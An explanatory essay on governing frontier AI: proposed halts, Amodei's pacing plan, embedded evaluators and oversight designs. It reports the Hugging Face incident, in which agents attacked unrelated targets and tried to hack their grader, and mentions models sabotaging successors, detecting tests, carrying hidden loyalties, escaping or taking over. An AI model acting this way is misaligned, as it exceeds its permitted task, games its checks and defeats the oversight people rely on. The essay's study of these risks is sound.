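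The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Inspectors would enforce this partly by interviewing researchers and relying on whistleblowers.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so it can change the rules quickly. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by tracing sales and checking for unexplained power consumption. The coalition would gather the chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors could check whether anyone was using them to train new models. It could impose sanctions on countries that refused to cooperate, and could disrupt their superintelligence projects if necessary.

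The United States and China both have to take part because neither can stop the race alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By December 2026 the lag was only about three months. If both countries paused but let others continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

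Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would open some routes to authoritarianism, but they think the present course opens more. They point out that AI could support mass surveillance, propaganda and police states, and a halt would keep the systems used for these purposes from becoming more capable. Whether they are right depends largely on how fast AI would otherwise advance. Someone who expects a few companies to have superintelligence within years may accept a new inspection system as the smaller danger, while someone who expects slow progress is more likely to see that system as the threat.

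They also admit that the treaty would give up America's lead in AI and might leak sensitive information to rivals. When they wrote it, they thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but they saw no political will to do so. The longer governments wait, the more chips they will have to find.

### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

In March 2026 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, made a more cautious case in an essay on capability restraint, the deliberate slowing or stopping of gains in AI capability for the sake of safety. He argues that safety work takes time, and that humanity may not survive if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy it. Carlsmith thinks that people who admit this could happen but oppose any significant restraint are in effect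 planning to die if it does.

He wants governments and companies to develop the means to slow down, in case they get stronger evidence that they need to. He doesn't argue that everyone should stop immediately.

Carlsmith argues that rivals may have reason to slow down together, contrary to the common objection that each gains by racing whatever the other does. In his example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its rival does. If both go slowly, the chance falls to 10%, and the resulting world is somewhere between what each country wants. If the rival is going to rush, your country has good reason to rush too, since winning would be safer and closer to what it wants. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%.

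Suppose your country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at r, and the compromise halfway between 1 and r. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + r)/2. Holding back is then better whenever r is above about 0.11, so your country would rush only if it thought a world led by its rival was nearly as bad as extinction.

As with the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing and restraint are then both stable outcomes, and a country that assumes its rival will cheat can cause the race it fears. The argument fails if one government thinks the danger from misalignment is negligible, because that government will rush even if it expects everyone else to hold back.

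Carlsmith also considers how long a delay would be worthwhile. If safe superintelligence could cure diseases and prevent wars, people would die while waiting for it. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a yearly risk of about 0.1% that something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, will permanently ruin humanity's future. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misalignment enough. The reduction needed is about 0.1 percentage points if one cares mostly about humanity's long-term survival, and about 1 point if one cares mostly about people alive today. He thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk that much each year for a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

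A halt might not last for decades. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. These efficiency gains would probably slow during a halt because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, though AI that does research could speed them up again. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could keep anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years.

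### How restraint could concentrate power

Carlsmith's main worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. He worries less about regulation within one country, because a national regulator doesn't need powerful AI of its own and several companies can still compete, as aircraft makers do.

Keeping the regulator separate from the developer is harder between rival countries. Suppose the United States wants an international body's permission to train a more capable model. It would have to show the inspectors how the model works, and some of them might be from China or secretly working for China. Chinese researchers could then use what the inspectors learned, possibly in a secret project that broke the agreement.

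There are ways around this, but they tend to concentrate power. The countries could share all their research, but that would bring them close to running a single project, and the leading country would have to give up its lead. One country or alliance could become strong enough to impose its rules on everyone else. That would require less trust, but the group enforcing the halt would have overwhelming military power. The countries could also approve no new systems, but then they would have no way to move forward once a system was safe enough.

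A ban on research would be harder to enforce than limits on computing power, because data centres are large and use a lot of power, whereas a few people can improve an algorithm without attracting attention. To be highly confident that nobody anywhere was doing so, governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith considers much scarier than monitoring chips. A halt could also help authoritarian countries if democracies obeyed it more faithfully or gave up a lead they already had.

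He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to operate openly, and making their powers expire unless governments renew them. He also points out that a halt would give countries time to adapt their checks and balances to AI. He supports significant work on restraint, but thinks that people who worry about misalignment should admit that the other downsides of restraint may sometimes be too great, even when a substantial risk of misalignment remains.

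### Who would control the chips

The strongest objection to a halt on these terms is that whoever controlled the world's AI chips would already have great power. The same chips are used to run existing models, so a body that controlled their use could decide who gets to use AI at all. It could cut off a company that criticised it or a country whose votes it disliked, and say the reason was secret. The US government's unexplained order against Fable 5 in June 2026 was similar.

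Under the treaty, two governments would have this power. Their rivalry might stop either from abusing it alone, but would do little to protect other countries if the two agreed. Most countries would be subject to an Executive Council on which they had no seat.

Exemptions would create a second privileged group. Carlsmith wants researchers to keep studying actual AI systems during a halt, since this research is the main reason to gain time. Armies will probably want exemptions for national security, and inspectors may want better AI to detect cheating. Each exemption would give someone abilities that everyone else had promised not to develop. The MAGIC proposal went furthest, since its one exempt facility would have had the only frontier AI in the world.

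Supporters of a halt can reply that the power to forbid superintelligence is much weaker than the power to use it. An agency that can only switch off chips still needs people to inspect data centres and enforce its orders, and those people can refuse. This is a good reply as long as the agency has no exceptional AI of its own, but existing models can already do much of the surveillance.

Buterin's all-or-nothing rule for approving chips would stop officials from favouring their friends, but it would not allow exemptions for safety research. The more work a halt allows, the more decisions someone has to make about who may do it.

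A short halt is easier to defend against this objection than a long one. Governments might only need to watch large clusters of specialised chips to enforce a halt for a few years, but a halt lasting decades would need a much more intrusive enforcer, and someone would have to decide when to lift it.

### The pacing dispute of 2026

Much of the 2026 dispute was about whether the leading companies could slow down together without a treaty. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures by 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later at least 1,171. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among those who signed it.

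They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow everyone down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and signing didn't commit their companies to anything.

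Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) and called for slower progress. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

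He had thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
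2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Amodei wrote that under the plan, companies would keep training models and making technical progress, but would take enough time to make the models safe. He also wanted to preserve America's lead, which Scher and colleagues are willing to give up.

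Rivals quickly expressed support. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, and *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their public agreement committed them to little, since the second step needed other companies to act and might be illegal.

An agreement between competitors to slow down faces a legal difficulty because it can look like a cartel. Customers might get worse products than they would if the companies competed. Earlier in the year, senators had tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the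 request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

By 21 September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). In October, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed another way to structure safety talks. Lawyers were still divided in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law already allowed genuine safety cooperation.

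An antitrust exemption is risky because companies that meet to agree on a safe pace could also agree on prices or on standards that newcomers can't afford. Congress could avoid much of this risk by setting the pace itself. If the law required every frontier developer to wait, the companies wouldn't need to make a private deal.

### Whether pacing would entrench the leaders

Critics suspected that Amodei's plan would protect the companies already ahead. Trent argues that the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat." Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In a newsletter summarising his argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November.

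Amodei's own essay partly supports the critics. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead and the revenue that comes with it.

But a slowdown at the frontier can also help companies that are behind, because a rule that limits only the most advanced models lets everyone else catch up. The rules are more likely to protect leading companies from competition if they also bind smaller developers, or if only large companies can afford to comply. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a good reason to let someone else write the rules, but it doesn't make slowing down a bad idea.

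### What the plan binds and what it requests

In September, Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei followed up on 30 November with an outline for legislation and further voluntary measures. He said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he still thought it could be done safely. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) give the main figures.

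| Measure | What Anthropic has done or promised | What it asks of others |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Has begun working with them | A law requiring them at every frontier company |
| A wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Slower training | Delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks | Legislation to pace the frontier |
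| Common limits for companies in democracies | Cannot do this alone | Agreement from rivals and help from governments |
| Coordination with China | Cannot do this alone | Talks between governments |

Even the commitments in the middle column are voluntary. Amodei compares Anthropic's evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. No such power backs the evaluators or the September accord with the White House.

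The six-week delay is a real sacrifice because, as Amodei wrote in a passage Lotz quotes, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic delayed mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and said it would wait longer if necessary.

The 14-day wait is harder to defend. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver has to stop, and that Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85. He supposes it will take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability once AI starts rapidly improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days to the timeline.

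Amodei's proposed legal wait would add between 360 and 540 days over the same six generations, close to the extra year or two he wanted in September. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because a company could keep using its previous model for research while it waited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate. He thinks the company is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and that this encourages its rivals to race too.

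## The case for central oversight with many developers

Amodei's proposed waits would bind his rivals only if somebody could enforce them. Supporters of central oversight want a public authority with the power to enforce them, while competing companies keep building and selling AI. Air travel already works this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an unsafe aircraft, but it doesn't make planes or run an airline.

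A similar regulator for AI, with no frontier AI of its own, could make the technology safer without giving anyone the advantage that makes a single project dangerous.

Central oversight could also remove much of the risk of having many developers. If each of twenty developers has a 5% chance of mistakenly releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so is about 64%, an example of the unilateralist's curse. If an overseer catches nine out of ten of these mistakes, the chance falls to about 9.5%, below the 14% for three developers with no overseer. This assumes that the overseer's errors are independent of the developers'. An overseer that relies on the companies' own tests will tend to miss the same dangers the companies miss.

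### Four powers

People who support oversight often disagree about what the overseer should be able to do. Four powers are involved:

- **Seeing:** access to models, training records, data centres and staff.
- **Setting rules:** deciding which models need testing and what they must pass.
- **Vetoing:** stopping a company from training, using or releasing a model.
- **Building or operating:** making frontier AI, or running it for one's own purposes.

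An oversight body that can only inspect developers' work can warn others, provided it may publish what it finds. If it can also set rules and veto developers' plans, it can ruin a company, but it still needs courts and police to enforce its decisions. A small group that operates frontier AI might not need other people's cooperation. The case for central oversight therefore depends on preventing the overseer from operating frontier AI itself.

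### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose a system for civilian AI modeled on airline regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its own aviation industry and leaves enforcement to governments. If a country falls short, the Federal Aviation Administration can bar its airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related policies, so a country has to meet the standards if it wants its airlines to reach the largest markets.

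Their equivalent for AI would work as follows:

1. An International AI Organization sets minimum safety standards together with national regulators and companies.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and inspects its own companies.
3. The organization checks whether the country's laws meet the standards and whether the country can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and may refuse to sell them AI chips.

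Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally each government would rather let others punish a rule-breaker. Under this proposal, the punishment would be the default, and governments would have to make an effort to avoid it. But the arrangement could unravel if one or two major markets left.

In one version of the standards, developers would need a license to train or release any model that took more than about 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues' treaty would ban training above the same limit. Companies that train large models would also need a license. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one too, and they couldn't rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

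This design spreads the four powers widely. The international organization mostly inspects governments, national regulators inspect companies and can stop them, and the companies build the AI. A small country could ask the organization to inspect its companies, but would still impose any penalties itself.

Trager and colleagues keep inspection national partly because they think technical secrets would probably spread if an international body scrutinised the most advanced companies. But setting good standards can require knowing those secrets. Suppose a company discovers how to train models with a tenth of the usual computing power. A model that used to take 10²⁵ operations would then take 10²⁴, right at the license threshold, and slightly smaller models would no longer need a license. The organization can't correct the threshold unless someone tells it about the discovery, and that disclosure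 could alert rivals.

As a partial solution, a regulator can use a model's test results and the amount of computing power that went into it to estimate the gain in efficiency without learning the method. A leading country could also recommend a stricter standard without explaining why, though other countries would have less reason to accept it.

The plan does much less to protect people from their own governments. It covers only civilian AI, because companies lead the field and Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slower and harder. A government could therefore pass every audit and still own an army of robots that obey one leader. The countries with the most advanced AI might also get reserved seats on the organization's board, as the most advanced nuclear countries do at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The seats might persuade them to join, but would give more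 influence to the governments that most need checking.

### A project that only pre-trains models

Tom Davidson's alternative centralizes only part of development. A single Western project would do frontier pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from enormous amounts of data, and assess the models for catastrophic risks. It could do further training only where those two jobs required it. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products, sell access and check the safety of particular uses. Intelsat, an international consortium, similarly owned communications satellites while national telephone companies sold the calls.

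Only one Western project could increase the computing power used in pre-training, so Western companies would no longer race one another to increase it. Because the project would be banned from everything outside its two jobs, it couldn't charge monopoly prices for services or use its AI and profits to lobby politicians. Competition between the companies would spread the benefits.

This separates building AI from operating it, but only partly. The project could train AI agents to do its own research. In Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's account of exclusive access, a developer's leaders stop needing their human researchers once AI can do the research. The project's staff would also have each model before anyone else. If one of them gave a base model a hidden loyalty, that loyalty might survive the companies' further training and reach all their products at once.

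The companies would provide some protection, because several competitors would study each base model closely and any of them would probably object if another got better terms. But they would all depend on one supplier, which might make them reluctant to accuse it of anything. They could also race to add capabilities in later stages of training. A monitor would have to know what the project's own AI agents were doing and be able to stop them. Davidson acknowledges that more work is needed to establish whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power.

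### What an overseer needs from the companies

Both designs need an overseer that understands frontier AI, and testing the finished product isn't enough. Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that final tests couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could sabotage its successor while still in internal use, and some models can tell when they are being tested.

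An overseer therefore needs access during development, and may need frontier AI to analyse what it finds. If it gets its own copy of the best model, there is another copy to steal and another group with the power to operate frontier AI. If it uses the company's copy on site, it depends on the company's cooperation unless the law guarantees access.

It also matters which part of government does the testing. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), a White House order in June put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks of frontier models. The agency breaks into foreign computer networks to gather intelligence, so it has its own uses for a model that finds security flaws. OpenAI wanted the job to go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department. A civilian agency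 would have less reason to keep dangerous capabilities for itself, but it would need other agencies' classified information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Any agency would also have to get its expertise from the industry. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line analysis of an OpenAI proposal, Khan (2026) points out that hardly anyone outside the leading companies knows how to evaluate their models. A good evaluator would have to hire those companies' former employees, many of whom might later want to go back. A draft bill in the House implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan thinks the main difficulty would be competing with industry salaries.

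OpenAI also wants CAISI to work with the companies to develop ways of measuring AI's ability to improve itself. Whoever designs those measurements largely decides what counts as dangerous, so even a neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's preferences. Khan recommends publishing the methods, having independent experts check them, and leaving the final decision to the agency. Rules on conflicts of interest could limit the revolving door between government and industry. She also questions the need for private assessors. With only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, and the companies wouldn't be paying the people who judge them.

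### Who should be able to stop a release

The two leading American companies gave opposite answers to this question in June 2026. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model that fails its tests and to reverse the release of one already on the market. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal Khan analysed, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release but would give it no power to approve or block them. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

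Khan describes this as a mandatory test whose result is close to advisory. A company that ignored a warning would face bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits, but neither would undo a catastrophe. She also sees an advantage in not having one government censor decide what every company may release.

The deadline matters as much as the veto. Suppose an agency can evaluate ten models a year and developers submit fifteen. Under OpenAI's rule, five would be released without a completed evaluation. If companies had to wait for permission, those five would be delayed, and officials could hurt a company they disliked by reviewing its application last. Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time, which would ease the problem provided the agency had enough money to finish the evaluations.

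A veto can also favor some companies over others even when nobody delays a model on purpose. The government's June order against Fable 5 stopped one company's model, although Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws. Amodei's proposal would make this harder, because a block would have to be based on a third party's assessment and concern one of four named risks. He also proposes that anyone facing government action have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. That could help a small developer challenge a decision, though the developer would still have to pay for the tests. Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it is about to join the leading companies.

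Amodei's June proposal covers the release of models, so it offers no clear way to stop a company from using a model internally after the model fails. He thinks governments may eventually need more aggressive measures, perhaps soon, if AI becomes less like an aeroplane and more like material for nuclear weapons.

### Who could see, publish and stop in 2026

By early December, Congress had enacted neither company's proposal. The White House accord of 29 September offered a voluntary substitute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page agreement, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu reports that its four layers of checks include outside evaluators and an independent supervisory board. The companies agreed to have independent auditors check whether their AI worked as intended, and to try to keep it from hacking other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump,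 AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but didn't say who would be on it.

Anthropic then let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, place six people inside the company. They have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto these conclusions, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

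OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication, but Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

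In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four assessors credible and their investigations valuable, but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

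| Arrangement | Who can see | Who can publish | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's June proposal | A government agency or authorised private testers | Not specified | The government, for four named risks |
| OpenAI's June proposal | CAISI and the assessors it certifies | The developer, which must disclose CAISI's findings | The developer |
| White House accord, September | Outside auditors working with the companies | Depends on each company's terms with its auditors | The company |
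| METR at Anthropic, October | Six METR staff with employee-like access | METR, subject to redactions | Anthropic |
| Assessors at OpenAI, November | Four organisations, each within an agreed scope | Each assessor, subject to redactions and requests for delay | OpenAI |

The last column covers only what each arrangement provides for. The US government could already stop a model by other means, as it did in June without publishing its evidence. The evaluators who arrived in the autumn had much better access and could explain their conclusions, but they couldn't stop a model.

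They are also limited in what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate safety concern because a detailed public report could intensify the race. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see.

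Evaluators can have some influence without a veto. When METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May, it published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. It said it would publish another review if further changes affected its opinion.

### Whether voluntary access is worth having

Critics doubt that evaluators can restrain a company that has invited them in. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet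 the legal standards of independence for accountants.

Karpf expects money to weaken the evaluators too. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He thinks an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. If the industry's backers paid evaluators as much as the companies pay their staff, the evaluators would depend on those backers. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

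Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess, and OpenAI's terms cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such rules can limit financial conflicts, but they do little about friendships and don't stop a company from ending the arrangement after a damaging report.

Supporters can reply that voluntary access is a first step towards a law. Congress can't usefully require inspections until people know how to do them, and Khan finds that neither the methods nor the pool of qualified assessors yet exists. The pilots could help create both. They also give legislators terms to copy or improve, such as METR's right to disclose redactions. The accord vaguely mentions future laws or regulations, and Amodei called it "a start". OpenAI wants periodic assessments by certified outsiders to become compulsory for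 the most capable developers.

But a voluntary arrangement can also make a law seem unnecessary. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. OpenAI's proposal carries a related danger because it would replace state laws on frontier safety with a federal one. Khan warns that if Congress cancelled state laws already in force, such as California's SB 53, before CAISI had working tests, it would put nothing effective in their place.

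A fairly modest law could fix the worst defects of the pilots by requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators and forbidding companies to dismiss them because of what they find. Khan proposes that companies file confidential, unredacted versions of their own safety reports with a regulator. If evaluators filed their reports the same way, the regulator would have much better evidence than the government offered for its order against Fable 5, and the companies' rivals would still not see it.

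## The case for temporary centralization, and whether it would end

A regulator that reads safety reports may be too slow if a catastrophic model is only months away. Some people would therefore accept a much greater concentration of power than any regulator has, as long as it ended with the acute risk period, the time when people can build advanced AI but the world has no reliable protection against its dangers.

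The case for a temporary monopoly is stronger than the case for a permanent one. If most of the danger falls within a few years, so do most of the benefits of restricting AI. A society can also recover from a few years of bad government, but not from extinction. While the danger lasted, a project without close rivals could stop for a few months whenever it found a problem. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests this could be hugely valuable. The project could also use the first AI systems capable of research for safety and defence, which would give supporters of diffusion the time they need to install air filters and fix software.

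Democracies already accept similar reasoning in wars and natural disasters. About 90% of countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. A state of emergency usually suspends some rights and gives the executive more power at the expense of parliament and the courts.

### Plans for getting through the danger

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building an AI to keep order while people worked out how to make a superintelligence that stays friendly as it redesigns itself. He argued that nobody could halt technology, that it would let small groups do ever more damage, and that governments were too slow to stop them. He thought Yudkowsky's plan for such a superintelligence was far beyond the science of the time, but that an AI about as far above humans as humans are above apes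 would be easier to build.

This "AI Nanny" would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a vast number of robots. Its fixed goals would include ending disease and scarcity, and blocking any technology that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to give up control within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

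However, the nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI, not back to people. If nobody knew how to build a safe successor by then, Goertzel suggested relaunching the nanny for another couple of centuries. He also considered that its developers might secretly make it obey them. He thought an open, international and democratic project would make this less likely, and that developers would have to fear that suspicious outsiders might torture them for the password. He replied "Oops" to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the launch.

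*Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), an academic version of the essay, also considers a nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever. According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of friendly AI. If they are right, people would have to do most of the work on friendly AI before they could build the nanny that was supposed to give them time for it.

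A pivotal act would take much less time than governing the world for two centuries. The idea, which comes largely from Yudkowsky, is that a single drastic action could end the acute risk period. In the best-known version, the first team to build an AI that safely follows instructions uses it to shut down every other AGI project, perhaps by destroying their chips. But other people could make more chips, so the team would have to keep watch or be ready to act again.

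Andrew Critch (2022) argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that even planning a pivotal act is dangerous. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system, but he disagrees that the first team has to stop them by force. He argues that a company working towards AGI will probably develop surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

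Meanwhile, Critch argues, the plan would do harm. The company would need staff who could tolerate a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world, which would make it hard to work with other institutions and lead employees to distrust one another. As people changed jobs, rivals would learn that the company might one day attack their hardware, and they would race harder and take more risks. Once the team had a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it before anyone could interfere. Critch wants humanity to be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan to do it. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, recommends many smaller actions by many people and institutions.

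Some readers replied that people favour pivotal acts because they don't expect governments to listen. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Events in 2026 partly support both sides. Mythos Preview was the kind of demonstration Critch had in mind, and within months the White House ordered evaluations of frontier models. But the accord that followed in September was voluntary.

Some philosophers hope to use the time for more than safety research. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity first protects itself from extinction and then works out what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. The reflection could take generations. It doesn't require a dictator, and people could hardly do it well without free debate. But someone would have to stop anyone who wanted to skip the debate and build a superintelligence, and everyone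 else would have to trust that enforcer for as long as the reflection lasted.

### A game in two stages

A simple game shows why it is hard to trust the enforcer. In the first stage, the public decides whether to give a leader exclusive control of advanced AI. The leader could be a company, a government or a coalition. In the second stage, the danger has passed and the leader decides whether to return control, which nobody can force it to do. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

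| Outcome | Public | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| The public refuses, and the danger continues | 50 | 30 |
| The public grants control, and the leader returns it | 80 | 60 |
| The public grants control, and the leader keeps it | 20 | 100 |

A selfish leader keeps control, because doing so yields a payoff of 100 instead of 60. The public can foresee this, so it refuses, since it would get 20 by agreeing and 50 by refusing. Both would have done better if the leader could have made a credible commitment to give up control. A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because the person making it either can't break it or would lose too much by doing so.

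Not every leader is selfish, so suppose the public thinks the leader will return control with probability q. Granting control is then worth 80q + 20(1 − q), which is more than the 50 from refusing when q is above one half. A frightened public values refusing less, so it will accept a lower q. If refusing is worth only 30, the public will grant control when q is above one sixth. If refusing is worth less than 20, it will grant control even if it is certain never to get it back. A leader can therefore gain power by exaggerating the danger as well as by being trustworthy.

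Outside force is the most direct way to change the leader's choice. Suppose a leader who keeps control has a probability p of being overthrown and left with nothing. Keeping control is then worth 100(1 − p), so returning it is better once p is above 40%.

Dividing control can also help, depending on the voting rule. Suppose three governments share control and each independently has a 60% chance of wanting to keep it. If keeping it requires all three to agree, they will keep it about 22% of the time. If it requires only two, they will keep it about 65% of the time, slightly worse than the 60% chance with one government.

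With an automatic expiry date, a leader who wants to stay has to break the rules openly. If the resulting loss of support reduces the value of keeping control from 100 to 80, the leader still does better by staying, because stepping down is worth 60. The loss would have to exceed 40 to change the decision. A smaller loss could be enough if the power itself stopped working on the expiry date. Buterin's proposal for chips that need fresh approval every week would have roughly that effect.

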